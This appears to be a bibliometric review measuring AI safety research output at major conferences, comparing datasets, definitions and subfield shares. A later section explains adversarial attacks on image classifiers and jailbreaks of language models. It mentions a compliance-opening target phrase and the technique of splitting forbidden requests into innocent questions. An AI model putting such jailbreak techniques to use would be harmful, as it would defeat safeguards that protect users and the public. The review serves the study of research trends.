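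The search terms probably explain much of this ranking. Papers from the databases had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data. The review also left out most preprints, where a lot of safety research first appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. Their 383 papers support this, but a search for "robust" was likely to find many papers about everyday reliability.

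The search by Azmi and colleagues was far narrower. They searched Scopus, a large database of research publications, for documents that used either phrase and found 2 from 2016, 19 from 2018, 86 from 2023 and 198 from 2024. They found 266 in total for 2018–2023, while ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles for the same years, roughly 170 times as many. Scopus and ETO's corpus cover different publications, but most of the gap must come from papers that meet ETO's definition without using either phrase.

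The number of documents using the phrases grew by 353% from 2018 to 2023, about as fast as the research that ETO counts, which grew by 312%. The number of documents using the phrases then more than doubled in 2024. The 608 documents had an average of only 6.5 citations, partly because more than half of them dated from 2024 or 2025. The 20 most cited received a third of all the citations.

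## Counting accepted papers at the main conferences

ETO's totals include AI articles from every field, so a medical journal paper on explaining X-ray readings counts as much as a paper at NeurIPS. Accepted papers at the main conferences measure adoption more directly, because other machine learning researchers review the submissions and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept only 20% to 30% of them.

Two counts from 2026 cover these conferences. In both, a language model classified every accepted paper from its title and abstract. This avoids some of the errors of keyword searches, since "alignment" can also mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a purely statistical term.

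### How the two counts work

The AI Safety Research Tracker is a public dataset with a searchable website. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. Its developers used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to assign each paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class is mainly for research on advanced models and on systems that pursue the wrong goals. It contains 2,328 papers, 4.2% of the total. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains.

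*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers that ten venues accepted from 2020 to 2025. The venues were NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR; the general AI conference AAAI; three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL); and three conferences on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva and Oduro mainly studied how AI research treats racial harm, but they first had to find the safety and ethics papers, which they did in two stages.

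In the screening stage, a DeepSeek model sorted papers into four classes almost identical to the tracker's. It was instructed to keep a paper as safety or ethics when in doubt, because the next stage could remove papers but not restore them. It kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

In the confirmation stage, another version of the model read those papers with longer instructions. It rated the safety or ethics concern as a side note, one of several equal goals, or the main goal, and papers with only a side note were removed. For example, a paper whose abstract describes a faster way to train chatbots and adds that the method also reduces harmful answers might pass screening, but confirmation should remove it. This stage removed 31% of the safety candidates and 19% of the ethics candidates, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

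The two counts overlap heavily. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supplied 59% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus, and for 2020, 2022 and 2023 both datasets have the same number of papers from those conferences. Where the two counts agree, the results hold under different instructions and with more venues. But a mistake that DeepSeek models tend to make would affect both counts.

### Papers and shares by year

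The tracker has these yearly totals:

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Silva and Oduro give yearly totals of safety papers for four of the six years they cover. Subtracting these from the overall total leaves 126 papers for 2021 and 2022 together.

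| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 126 | 16,935 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 | 6.4% |

In the tracker, the number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, a 111-fold increase. The total number of accepted papers rose 4.4-fold over the same period, so safety's share rose 25-fold. If that share had stayed at its 2019 level, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers. Nearly all of the growth therefore came from the increase in share.

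Both multiples depend on the nine papers from 2019. The true rise in share would be 19-fold if the classifier had missed three safety papers that year, and 38-fold if it had wrongly included three. Measured from 2020, the rise is 12-fold. The percentages are more reliable than the multiples. Fewer than 1 in 100 accepted papers was a safety paper before 2023, compared with about 1 in 12 in 2026.

The tracker's 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS because its developers finished counting before that year's conference. The omission affects the number of safety papers more than their share of all papers, since the three conferences have had similar shares. If NeurIPS 2026 accepted as many papers as in 2025, and 8.3% of them were about safety, it would add roughly 440 safety papers to the 999 already counted.

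Silva and Oduro's figures show a 38-fold rise in safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and a 13-fold rise in their share. The multiple is again sensitive to which papers are counted. They report that the share of papers classed as safety at the screening stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the confirmed share in every year. The screened share therefore rose only three- or fourfold, from 2% to 2.5% in 2020 to around 8% in 2025. In percentage points, the two shares rose by about the same amount. The multiples differ because the confirmation stage removed most of the 2020 candidates but only a minority of those from 2025.

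### The jump between 2023 and 2024

Both counts show a sharp rise in 2024, and the figures are strikingly close:

| Change from 2023 to 2024 | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 101 → 370 (3.7-fold) | 160 → 580 (3.6-fold) |
| All accepted papers | Up 35% | Up 35% |
| Safety share | 1.5% → 4.2% | 1.5% → 4.0% |

In the tracker, safety papers' share of the total never rose by more than 0.6 percentage points in a year before 2024. Since then it has risen by about 2 to 2.6 points every year. Between 2023 and 2025, the three conferences' yearly output grew by 5,630 papers, and safety papers made up 11% of that increase.

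Conferences accept papers months after the research begins, so much of the work behind the 2024 figures probably dates from 2023. Silva and Oduro point out that other writers also date the rise of AI safety as an institutional concern to 2023.

Some of the increase may be due to relabelling. Researchers might have described a method for making chatbots less rude as "controlled text generation" in 2021 but as "alignment" in 2024, and a classifier given only the title and abstract could count the later paper and miss the earlier one.

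### Safety overtakes ethics in 2025

In Silva and Oduro's data, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. Ethics papers also grew as a share of all accepted papers, from 4.6% (318 papers) in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025, but safety grew much faster. Over all six years, there were still almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

Safety's lead of 69 papers is small given that the confirmation stage removed nearly 1,000 candidates from each class, and a slightly stricter or looser test could reverse the order. The lead is much firmer at the machine learning and language-processing conferences, where safety had 1,255 papers and ethics had 836. Almost a third of the 2025 ethics papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 27 safety papers that year.

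The finding that one category overtook the other also depends on how the study defines safety and ethics. For example, it counts privacy as ethics, and it counts most research on the reliability of ordinary models as neither.

### Which subfields the accepted papers belong to

The tracker divides safety research into 17 subdomains, and Silva and Oduro divide it into 19, most with the same names. Each ranking counts a paper only under its main subdomain, so a paper that attacks a model to improve its training counts once. The percentages below are shares of safety papers, not of all accepted papers.

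| Subdomain | What it covers | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models work internally | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | Training models to follow human intentions or values | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to deliberately altered inputs | 12.8% | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | Searching for inputs that make a model behave harmfully | 12.3% | 19.3% |
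| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against harmful use | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities such as hacking | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Monitoring | Watching a model for signs of trouble | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 1.9% | 0.9% |
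| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Control | Limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting and planning for AI's development | 0.3% | 0.3% |
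| Model organisms | Models given a harmful trait on purpose, for study | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | Misuse of AI in biology | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Testing for harmful, biased or untrustworthy output | No such heading | 4.2% |
| Auditing | Independent checks on AI systems | No such heading | 0.6% |

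Interpretability ranks first in both the tracker and Silva and Oduro's study. Together with alignment training and red-teaming, it accounts for 60% of the safety papers in the tracker and 72% of those in the study.

The two datasets differ most on adversarial robustness and red-teaming. The tracker has about equal numbers of papers on each, while Silva and Oduro have more than three times as many on red-teaming as on robustness. But the two topics together make up 25% of safety papers in both datasets, so much of the difference may come from how papers were divided between them. For example, a paper on hiding a forbidden request inside a picture could fit either topic. The language-processing conferences in Silva and Oduro's dataset may also have contributed more papers on attacking chatbots.

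Dangerous-capability evaluations have a larger share in the tracker, possibly for a similar reason. Silva and Oduro put 104 papers under two other headings for tests and audits. The tracker doesn't have these headings, so similar papers had to go under its other ones.

The differences among the rarest topics are too small to interpret. Control, for example, has nine papers in one dataset and two in the other. But these topics are rare at the main conferences in both datasets, and some of them are prominent in public discussion of AI risk. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk together account for 101 of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers and 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182.

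The agendas include anomaly detection, calibration and machine ethics, but neither list has a heading for them, so the rankings cannot show whether researchers took them up. Reward learning also has no heading of its own, although alignment training and scalable oversight partly overlap with it.

### How the mix has changed

Each ranking combines several years but mostly reflects the latest ones, because 91% of the tracker's safety papers and 85% of Silva and Oduro's date from 2024 or later. A topic that dominated in 2020 could have almost no effect on the overall percentages.

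In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. The groups that include attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro describe this as a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them.

Based on the percentages, interpretability and monitoring grew from 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, or from 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted papers. Their share of safety papers fell only because other safety topics grew even faster.

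The main conferences accepted six agent foundations papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The conferences and the rest of safety research grew over the same period, so the topic's share of safety papers fell from 18% to 0.6%. Adoption was still weak, but Silva and Oduro overstate the decline when they write that the topic almost disappeared.

In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest safety subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Attention therefore seems to have moved at first from attacking and defending models towards understanding them, the opposite of the shift that Silva and Oduro's data suggest. The early numbers are small, with only 105 safety papers in the tracker from 2020 to 2022. Silva and Oduro also class attacks on ordinary image classifiers as reliability work, which removes much of the older work on adversarial examples. The two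 datasets agree on the order of the subdomains only for recent years, when there are enough papers to make the order meaningful.

### Stanford's count of responsible AI papers

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has a longer-running count based on keywords. It covers papers on "responsible AI", a broad term for work on making AI safe, fair, private and transparent, at AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. The latest edition, *AI Index Report 2026*, has figures up to 2025. A paper can count under more than one topic, so the topic counts add up to more than the total.

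| Year | Security and safety | Fairness and bias | Transparency and explainability | Privacy and data governance | All responsible AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 162 | 57 | 89 | 39 | 329 |
| 2020 | 168 | 98 | 134 | 124 | 489 |
| 2021 | 215 | 150 | 189 | 150 | 644 |
| 2022 | 285 | 169 | 231 | 92 | 696 |
| 2023 | 276 | 212 | 393 | 213 | 992 |
| 2024 | 521 | 408 | 355 | 186 | 1,278 |
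| 2025 | 641 | 462 | 405 | 248 | 1,521 |

Security and safety was the largest topic in 2025 and added the most papers. Stanford HAI also calls it the fastest-growing, but it grew by 23% that year, while privacy grew by 33%. Since 2019, security and safety has grown fourfold, the smallest proportional increase of the four topics, while fairness has grown eightfold.

Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six conferences rose by 36% from 2024 to 2025, faster than the number of security and safety papers, which lowered the topic's share from about 4.4% to 4.0%. The share had been 3.1% in 2020 and 4.3% in 2022, so it moved up and down within a narrow range.

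Stanford HAI's count rose much less steeply than the tracker's. In 2019, Stanford HAI's keyword search found 162 security and safety papers at six conferences, while the tracker listed nine safety papers at three. In 2025, Stanford HAI found 641 and the tracker listed 744, despite covering half as many conferences. Stanford HAI's topic probably includes a lot of older security research, such as attacks on image classifiers, that the tracker puts in its reliability class. Stanford HAI's keywords may also miss recent work on language models that uses newer terms.

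The 2024 jump also appears in Stanford HAI's figures, where security and safety papers increased by 89%. Fairness papers increased by 92% that year, so the jump was not limited to safety.

Shares at individual conferences can swing widely from year to year. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the responsible AI share at NeurIPS fell from 13.8% in 2023 to 9.0% in 2024, while the share at ICML rose from 3.4% to 8.2%. The two conferences are so similar that a change in the data or in how well the keywords worked seems more likely than researchers' interests moving in opposite directions within a year. Small yearly movements in the table are therefore unreliable.

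### What the main conferences leave out

The tracker lists 585 safety papers for 2019–2024. ETO's figures imply about 56,000 safety articles for the same years, almost 100 times as many. ETO's broader definition explains only part of the gap, because most research articles of any kind appear outside these three conferences.

The tracker leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, and its developers acknowledge that a large part of safety research appears in those forms. Silva and Oduro also excluded journals and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Excluding those tracks could undercount evaluation research, because a new test for dangerous abilities is often a benchmark. The tracker probably excludes them too, since its totals closely match Silva and Oduro's. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg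 and Miller, 2025), which covers 102,329 conference papers under a broader definition of safety, also excludes preprints.

These counts miss more work in some subfields than in others. Stanford HAI warned in its 2025 edition that it probably undercounted privacy research, because some of it goes to specialist security conferences. Research on attacks on models is probably undercounted for the same reason. Research on how robots learn what people want may go to robotics conferences, which none of these counts include.

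Main-conference counts also favour work that fits the format of a conference paper. Reviewers can easily judge a new attack that raises the success rate on a standard test from 40% to 70%. A proposal for supervising systems that do not exist yet is harder to test and may never be accepted, even if many people are working on it. A low count can therefore mean that few researchers took up a topic, that they published elsewhere, or that reviewers rejected their papers.

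## How the definition of safety changes the result

Published estimates of safety's share of AI research range from 0.3% to 8.3%. The studies cover different years, start from different corpora and define safety differently. Some of the data allow comparisons in which only one of these factors varies.

| What changes | What stays the same | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Year | The tracker's definition and conferences (no NeurIPS in 2026) | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
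| Corpus | Roytburg and Miller's definition and period | 4% of papers at language-processing conferences, 91% at FAccT (safety and ethics together) |
| Definition | Silva and Oduro's ten venues, 2020–2025 | 4.6% after screening, 3.1% after confirmation |

The year alone can produce the whole range. It also explains why the tracker's overall share, 4.2%, is higher than Silva and Oduro's 3.1%. The tracker includes 2026, its record year, while Silva and Oduro stop at 2025. For 2020–2025, the tracker's share is 3.2%.

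The choice of corpus affects the results most when the corpus includes specialist conferences. FAccT, AIES and EAAMO published only 2.3% of the 2025 papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus, but including them raises the ethics share from 4.2% to 6.0%. The safety share is 6.4% with or without them.

When sources differ in both their definition of safety and their corpus, the effect of the definition can be hard to isolate. Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro, yet they class only 2.8% of their corpus as purely about safety. Their corpus leaves out NeurIPS and ICML for 2025, when safety papers were most common, and includes workshop papers and demonstrations. ETO's share for 2019–2024 is about 3% and the tracker's is 1.9%, but ETO has both a broader definition and a broader corpus, so the two figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

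### Five papers under four definitions

Five typical papers show where the definitions part:

- An **adversarial attack on an image classifier** changes a few pixels so that the program mistakes a cat for a toaster.
- A **jailbreak** is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse.
- A **feature-attribution method** shows which parts of an input, such as the income line in a loan application, most influenced the output.
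- A **fairness algorithm** adjusts a hiring program so that it selects equally qualified men and women at the same rate.
- **Differentially private training** adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals almost nothing about any one person's data.

| Paper | ETO | Tracker | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an image classifier | Safety | Probably reliability, sometimes safety | Reliability | Safety |
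| Jailbreak | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Feature attribution | Safety | Reliability | Reliability | Safety |
| Fairness algorithm | Safety | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics |
| Private training | Usually not safety | Probably ethics | Ethics | Ethics |

Only jailbreak research counts as safety research under all four definitions. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers, including 20 of each type and no others on these subjects. Safety papers would make up 8% of the total under ETO's definition, 6% under Roytburg and Miller's, and 2% under Silva and Oduro's.

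Silva and Oduro split some research topics between ethics and safety. They class privacy-preserving training as ethics but attacks that extract training data from a language model as safety, even though the first is a defence against the second. They class an explanation for someone refused a loan as ethics, and a study of how models represent information as safety, even if it uses a toy model. Work on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless the paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem, for example by building a filter against harmful answers.

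The distinction between attacks on image classifiers and attacks on language models matters most for measuring adoption. If only the latter count as safety research, a group that spent years attacking image classifiers and then turned to chatbots would appear in the data as new safety researchers, although its research question had hardly changed. Such moves could account for part of the growth since 2023, but neither Silva and Oduro's totals nor the tracker's show how much.

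### The same papers with two sets of labels

In an appendix, Silva and Oduro tested the effect of the definition directly. They searched their own dataset for Roytburg and Miller's papers by title, venue and year, and found 4,317 of the 5,446 from venues that both studies cover. They then compared Roytburg and Miller's labels with those from their own screening stage:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics in screening | Safety in screening | Reliability in screening | General machine learning in screening |
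|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies mostly agree about ethics, but on safety they agree about little more than a quarter of the papers. The confirmation stage would probably have lowered that figure.

Silva and Oduro trace the disagreement to the 2021 agenda. Roytburg and Miller follow its broad definition of safety, so they include robustness, uncertainty and all explainability research, most of which Silva and Oduro class as reliability. If Silva and Oduro counted their reliability class as safety, agreement on the 1,882 papers would rise from 27.3% to 58.3%.

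Silva and Oduro class the remaining 32.1%, about 600 papers, as general machine learning. In their view, these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. "Conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, keeps a system from overrating actions it has little data about. Some of these papers may still be relevant to adoption, because a paper on safe exploration, one of the five problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), can easily look like ordinary reinforcement learning.

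Agreement also varied by venue, from 96.6% at FAccT and 95.3% at AIES to 37.3% at NeurIPS. The definition therefore matters most at conferences like NeurIPS, where adoption by machine learning researchers should be visible.

The broader definition missed some papers that the narrower one included. Only about 680 of the matched papers passed Silva and Oduro's screening as safety, out of 3,172 in their whole corpus. The missing NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025 explain part of this gap, but roughly 1,500 of the 3,172 date from before 2025. Even allowing for failed title matches, Roytburg and Miller's filters must have missed several hundred of these earlier papers.

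Roytburg and Miller's keyword search is a likely reason, because a language model read only the papers that contained at least one keyword. The keywords they published include "adversarial testing" and "AI robustness", but not "adversarial example" or "differential privacy". A paper on either subject might pass the search only because it also contained a general word such as "validation".

The filters also gave different results for similar conferences. The keywords matched 13% of NeurIPS papers but 6% of ICLR and ICML papers. The language model then kept 53% of the NeurIPS candidates and 98% of the ICLR ones. Research interests at the three conferences are too alike to explain these differences, so something in the data or the search probably varied.

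### Which topic led from 2020 to 2022

For these early years, the tracker ranks adversarial robustness first, while Silva and Oduro's data show interpretability and monitoring well ahead. Both results can be right, because the two studies ranked different sets of papers.

Few people were attacking chatbots in 2020, and most research on adversarial examples concerned image classifiers. Silva and Oduro's rules excluded that work from safety but included interpretability studies of small experimental models, and both choices favoured interpretability. The tracker's result suggests that its classifier counted at least some attacks on image classifiers as safety research. The corpora may also have contributed to the difference, since Silva and Oduro include language-processing conferences, where researchers study what language models represent.

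Silva and Oduro counted only 34 safety papers in 2020, so a small change in scope could have reversed the order of topics. About 19 of the papers were on interpretability and monitoring, and about six were on attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations combined. Moving 14 to 20 papers on adversarial robustness from reliability to safety would have put robustness first. Many papers were candidates for such a move, since Stanford HAI's keyword search found 168 papers on security and safety at six conferences that year. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable in any year with fewer than 50 safety papers.

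The CSET clusters, in which robustness ranked ahead of interpretability, are better evidence of which topic had more researchers. They include both attacks on image classifiers and ordinary explanation methods, and they contain thousands of papers rather than dozens.

### How consistently the classifiers worked

A definition is only useful if a classifier applies it consistently. To check this, Silva and Oduro gave samples of the papers they studied to another language model, Gemma 4, with the same instructions as the DeepSeek models that produced their results. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

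Correcting for chance agreement matters because most papers are not about safety or ethics. Screening kept about 12% of papers, and two labellers who each kept a random 12% would agree on about 79%, mostly by both rejecting the same papers. The actual models gave the same label to 98%. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is (98 − 79) ÷ (100 − 79), or about 0.9. Silva and Oduro's exact figure is 0.89.

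The models agreed less about whether a safety or ethics concern was a real aim of the paper, which is the test in the confirmation stage. They gave the same answer for 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). These figures imply about 72% agreement by chance, which is high because both models passed most papers. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided results, was 0.79.

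One of the two researchers then read the titles and abstracts of the papers on which the models disagreed:

| Question | Disagreements | Human sided with DeepSeek | Human sided with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should screening keep the paper? | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Is the concern a real aim of the paper? | 34 | 29 | 5 |

In all 18 screening errors, DeepSeek kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped, such as one on bias in the statistical sense. This fits its instruction to keep doubtful papers. The review supports DeepSeek's judgement in the confirmation stage more strongly than the kappa of 0.46 suggests, but it covers only 34 disputed papers.

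The division into subfields was more consistent. The models agreed on the broad group of subfields for 85% of the papers compared, with a kappa of 0.83. This makes rankings of large topics more credible, but the comparison includes ethics papers and does not separately test the finer headings, such as red-teaming and adversarial robustness.

Nobody reviewed the papers on which both models agreed, so if both misclassified a certain kind of paper, the error would go unnoticed and count as agreement. A high kappa also cannot show that a definition is good, since both models followed the same one.

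Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two human annotators who checked 120 of their filter's decisions. But the annotators agreed on 111 of the 120, which is exactly 92.5%, so the figure appears to be raw agreement, uncorrected for chance. If about half of the papers passed the filter, as in the full dataset, kappa would be about 0.85. That is still good agreement, and higher than the kappa suggested by the 75% raw agreement among CSET researchers using ETO's definition, but the samples differ too much for a strict comparison.

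### Reasons for a broad or a narrow definition

A broad collection such as ETO's is useful to people who define safety differently. Each person can select the papers that fit their definition, but could not recover papers that a narrow collection had left out. This advantage depends on subfield labels, which ETO's safety data lack.

A broad definition also fits the history better, because any test of whether researchers took up the 2021 agenda has to count robustness papers. Silva and Oduro's rules exclude papers on protecting image classifiers from the safety total. Broad definitions can also include work that belongs to more than one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), who analysed 3,550 papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, argue that safety and ethics researchers should work together on "bridging problems".

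The main argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one counts work as safety research even if it would have happened anyway. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* collects research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, and applies a narrow definition of this kind. In a discussion of the database, one of its maintainers called papers by Hendrycks, the lead author of the 2021 agenda, "very borderline". The maintainer praised their quality but thought such work would exist even if nobody were worried about transformative AI.

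That test comes closest to measuring whether concern about advanced AI changed what researchers study, but it requires guessing what they would otherwise have studied, and a title and abstract rarely give enough information for that. Two researchers could write nearly identical papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs, one because of a faulty medical scanner and the other out of concern that a future system might escape human control.

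Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition for a different reason. AI companies' safety frameworks use a similar one to decide which risks require action, and Silva and Oduro wanted to measure what it leaves out. They criticize the definition themselves, arguing that it treats racial harm as a lesser problem than catastrophe. It is narrower than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which includes malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. Their figures are therefore suited to measuring research on advanced models, but they cannot show how much of the 2016 and 2021 agendas other researchers adopted.

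## Robustness and anomaly detection

Machine learning researchers took up adversarial robustness and anomaly detection on a large scale, but mostly did not call the work safety research. Counts of safety papers at the main conferences therefore include only part of the research on adversarial examples and very little on anomaly detection.

### How adversarial examples became a field

Attacks on learning systems are older than the safety agendas. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite work from 2004 on getting spam past an email filter. The modern field grew out of *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, the earlier of the two founding papers from 2014 and 2015. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini illustrated that paper's main finding with a photograph of a tabby cat, which a leading image classifier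 recognised with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, the classifier labelled the picture guacamole with 99% confidence.

The attack is closely related to ordinary training. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that solves this problem:

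maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), where |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*

Here *L* is the loss and *ε* is the largest change allowed. A common limit is 8/255, which means each pixel value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. Researchers measure how many test images the model still classifies correctly under attack.

With a fixed limit and a single score, anyone could propose a defence and compare it with earlier ones. An expert could also check a defence fairly quickly, and Carlini said he could do it in two days. This probably helped the topic spread, since a new group needed only a standard set of images and a model to attack.

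Carlini's records show how fast the literature on adversarial examples grew. Carlini (2018) published a reading list for newcomers, which by November 2019 linked to a full list of more than 1,000 papers. In his talk, about ten years after the first paper, he put the total at over 9,000. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the full list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A research group at Waseda now continues it with a classifier trained on those entries.

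If the 2019 total was between 1,000 and 2,000, the list then gained an average of at least 2,000 papers a year, at least as many as in all the years through 2019 combined. The fast growth that Toner and Acharya saw in their robustness clusters from about 2017 was an early part of this increase.

The field had also reached the main conferences by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences recently published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and defeated all of them. The defences' inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat one particular defence.

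Repeated failures of published defences kept the problem open and left room for more papers. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counts over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Carlini examined one defence from a leading security conference that seemed to make a classifier more accurate under attack, raising its score from 92% to 100% on a sample of images. He changed one character in the code so that the attack moved the pixels in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

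New attack methods became rarer while the number of papers kept rising. Lorenz (2024), who compiled a list modeled on Carlini's, included a timeline of 19 common attacks. Fifteen date from 2019 or earlier, including seven from 2019. The timeline is one researcher's selection, and recent methods have had less time to become common, but it is consistent with most later papers refining or applying existing ideas.

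The machine learning community took up the original problem by almost any count, but thousands of papers brought only modest progress on it. Carlini said that the best scores on a standard set of small images had levelled off after 2020. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of DiffPure, a leading defence in early 2023. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, a classifier with this defence was right 74% of the time on unaltered images and 43% of the time when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

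### The move to language models

With the arrival of chatbots, robustness researchers began to study jailbreaks, which, like adversarial examples, are inputs designed to make a model fail. Rando and colleagues compare the two problems and conclude that jailbreaks are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

| | Attack on an image classifier | Jailbreak of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | Harmful content, which has no formal definition |
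| Limits on the attacker | A small change to each pixel | Usually none on the prompt; some attackers also retrain the model |
| How researchers find attacks | Mostly by automatic optimisation | Often by hand |
| How they measure success | Accuracy on a test set | Usually the judgement of another language model |
| The model under test | Usually known and unchanging | Often closed, and updated without notice |

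Automatic attacks are harder on text because words cannot be changed in small increments. There is also no simple function that determines whether a reply contains usable bomb-making instructions. Researchers often use a substitute goal, such as maximising the chance that the reply opens with a phrase like "Sure, here is how". But a model can open that way and then write nothing useful, or give dangerous help after a different opening.

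The results are also hard to score. Rando and colleagues point out that many automatic judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A defence can score well by refusing every request.

Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images in one respect. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier should answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others. But people can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, so it is still difficult to establish that a model will never reveal the information.

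Attention at conferences has moved toward red-teaming. The tracker lists 286 red-teaming papers for 2019–2026, and Silva and Oduro's percentages imply about 420 at their ten venues for 2020–2025. Because the tracker has only 114 safety papers of any kind from before 2023, at least 172 of its red-teaming papers, and probably far more, date from 2023 or later.

Part of this growth follows the growth of language-model research. ETO found more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with annual output rising by 886%. Red-teaming could have grown just as much without attracting a larger share of language-model researchers.

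### One continuing field or a new one

Some prominent researchers moved from image classifiers to language models. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke thirteen image-classifier defences in 2020, also co-authored Rando and Zhang's paper on language models. In a talk, *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, the computer scientist Dawn Song presented attacks on language models as progress within a single field of adversarial attacks.

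Some ideas also carried over from simpler models to language models. Carlini's 2018 reading list included work on transferability, meaning that an attack designed for one classifier often works on another. Song reported that attacks developed on open language models likewise worked on closed ones. Rando and colleagues discuss three more problems that researchers had already studied in simpler models: poisoned training data, how to tell whether a model was trained on a particular record, and how to remove a record's influence after training.

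Other evidence suggests a divide in this research. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that little knowledge seemed to pass between research on image attacks and research on text attacks. ETO found a separate cluster of papers on the security and safety of language models, which suggests that these papers are more closely linked to one another than to the older literature, though they may still cite it often.

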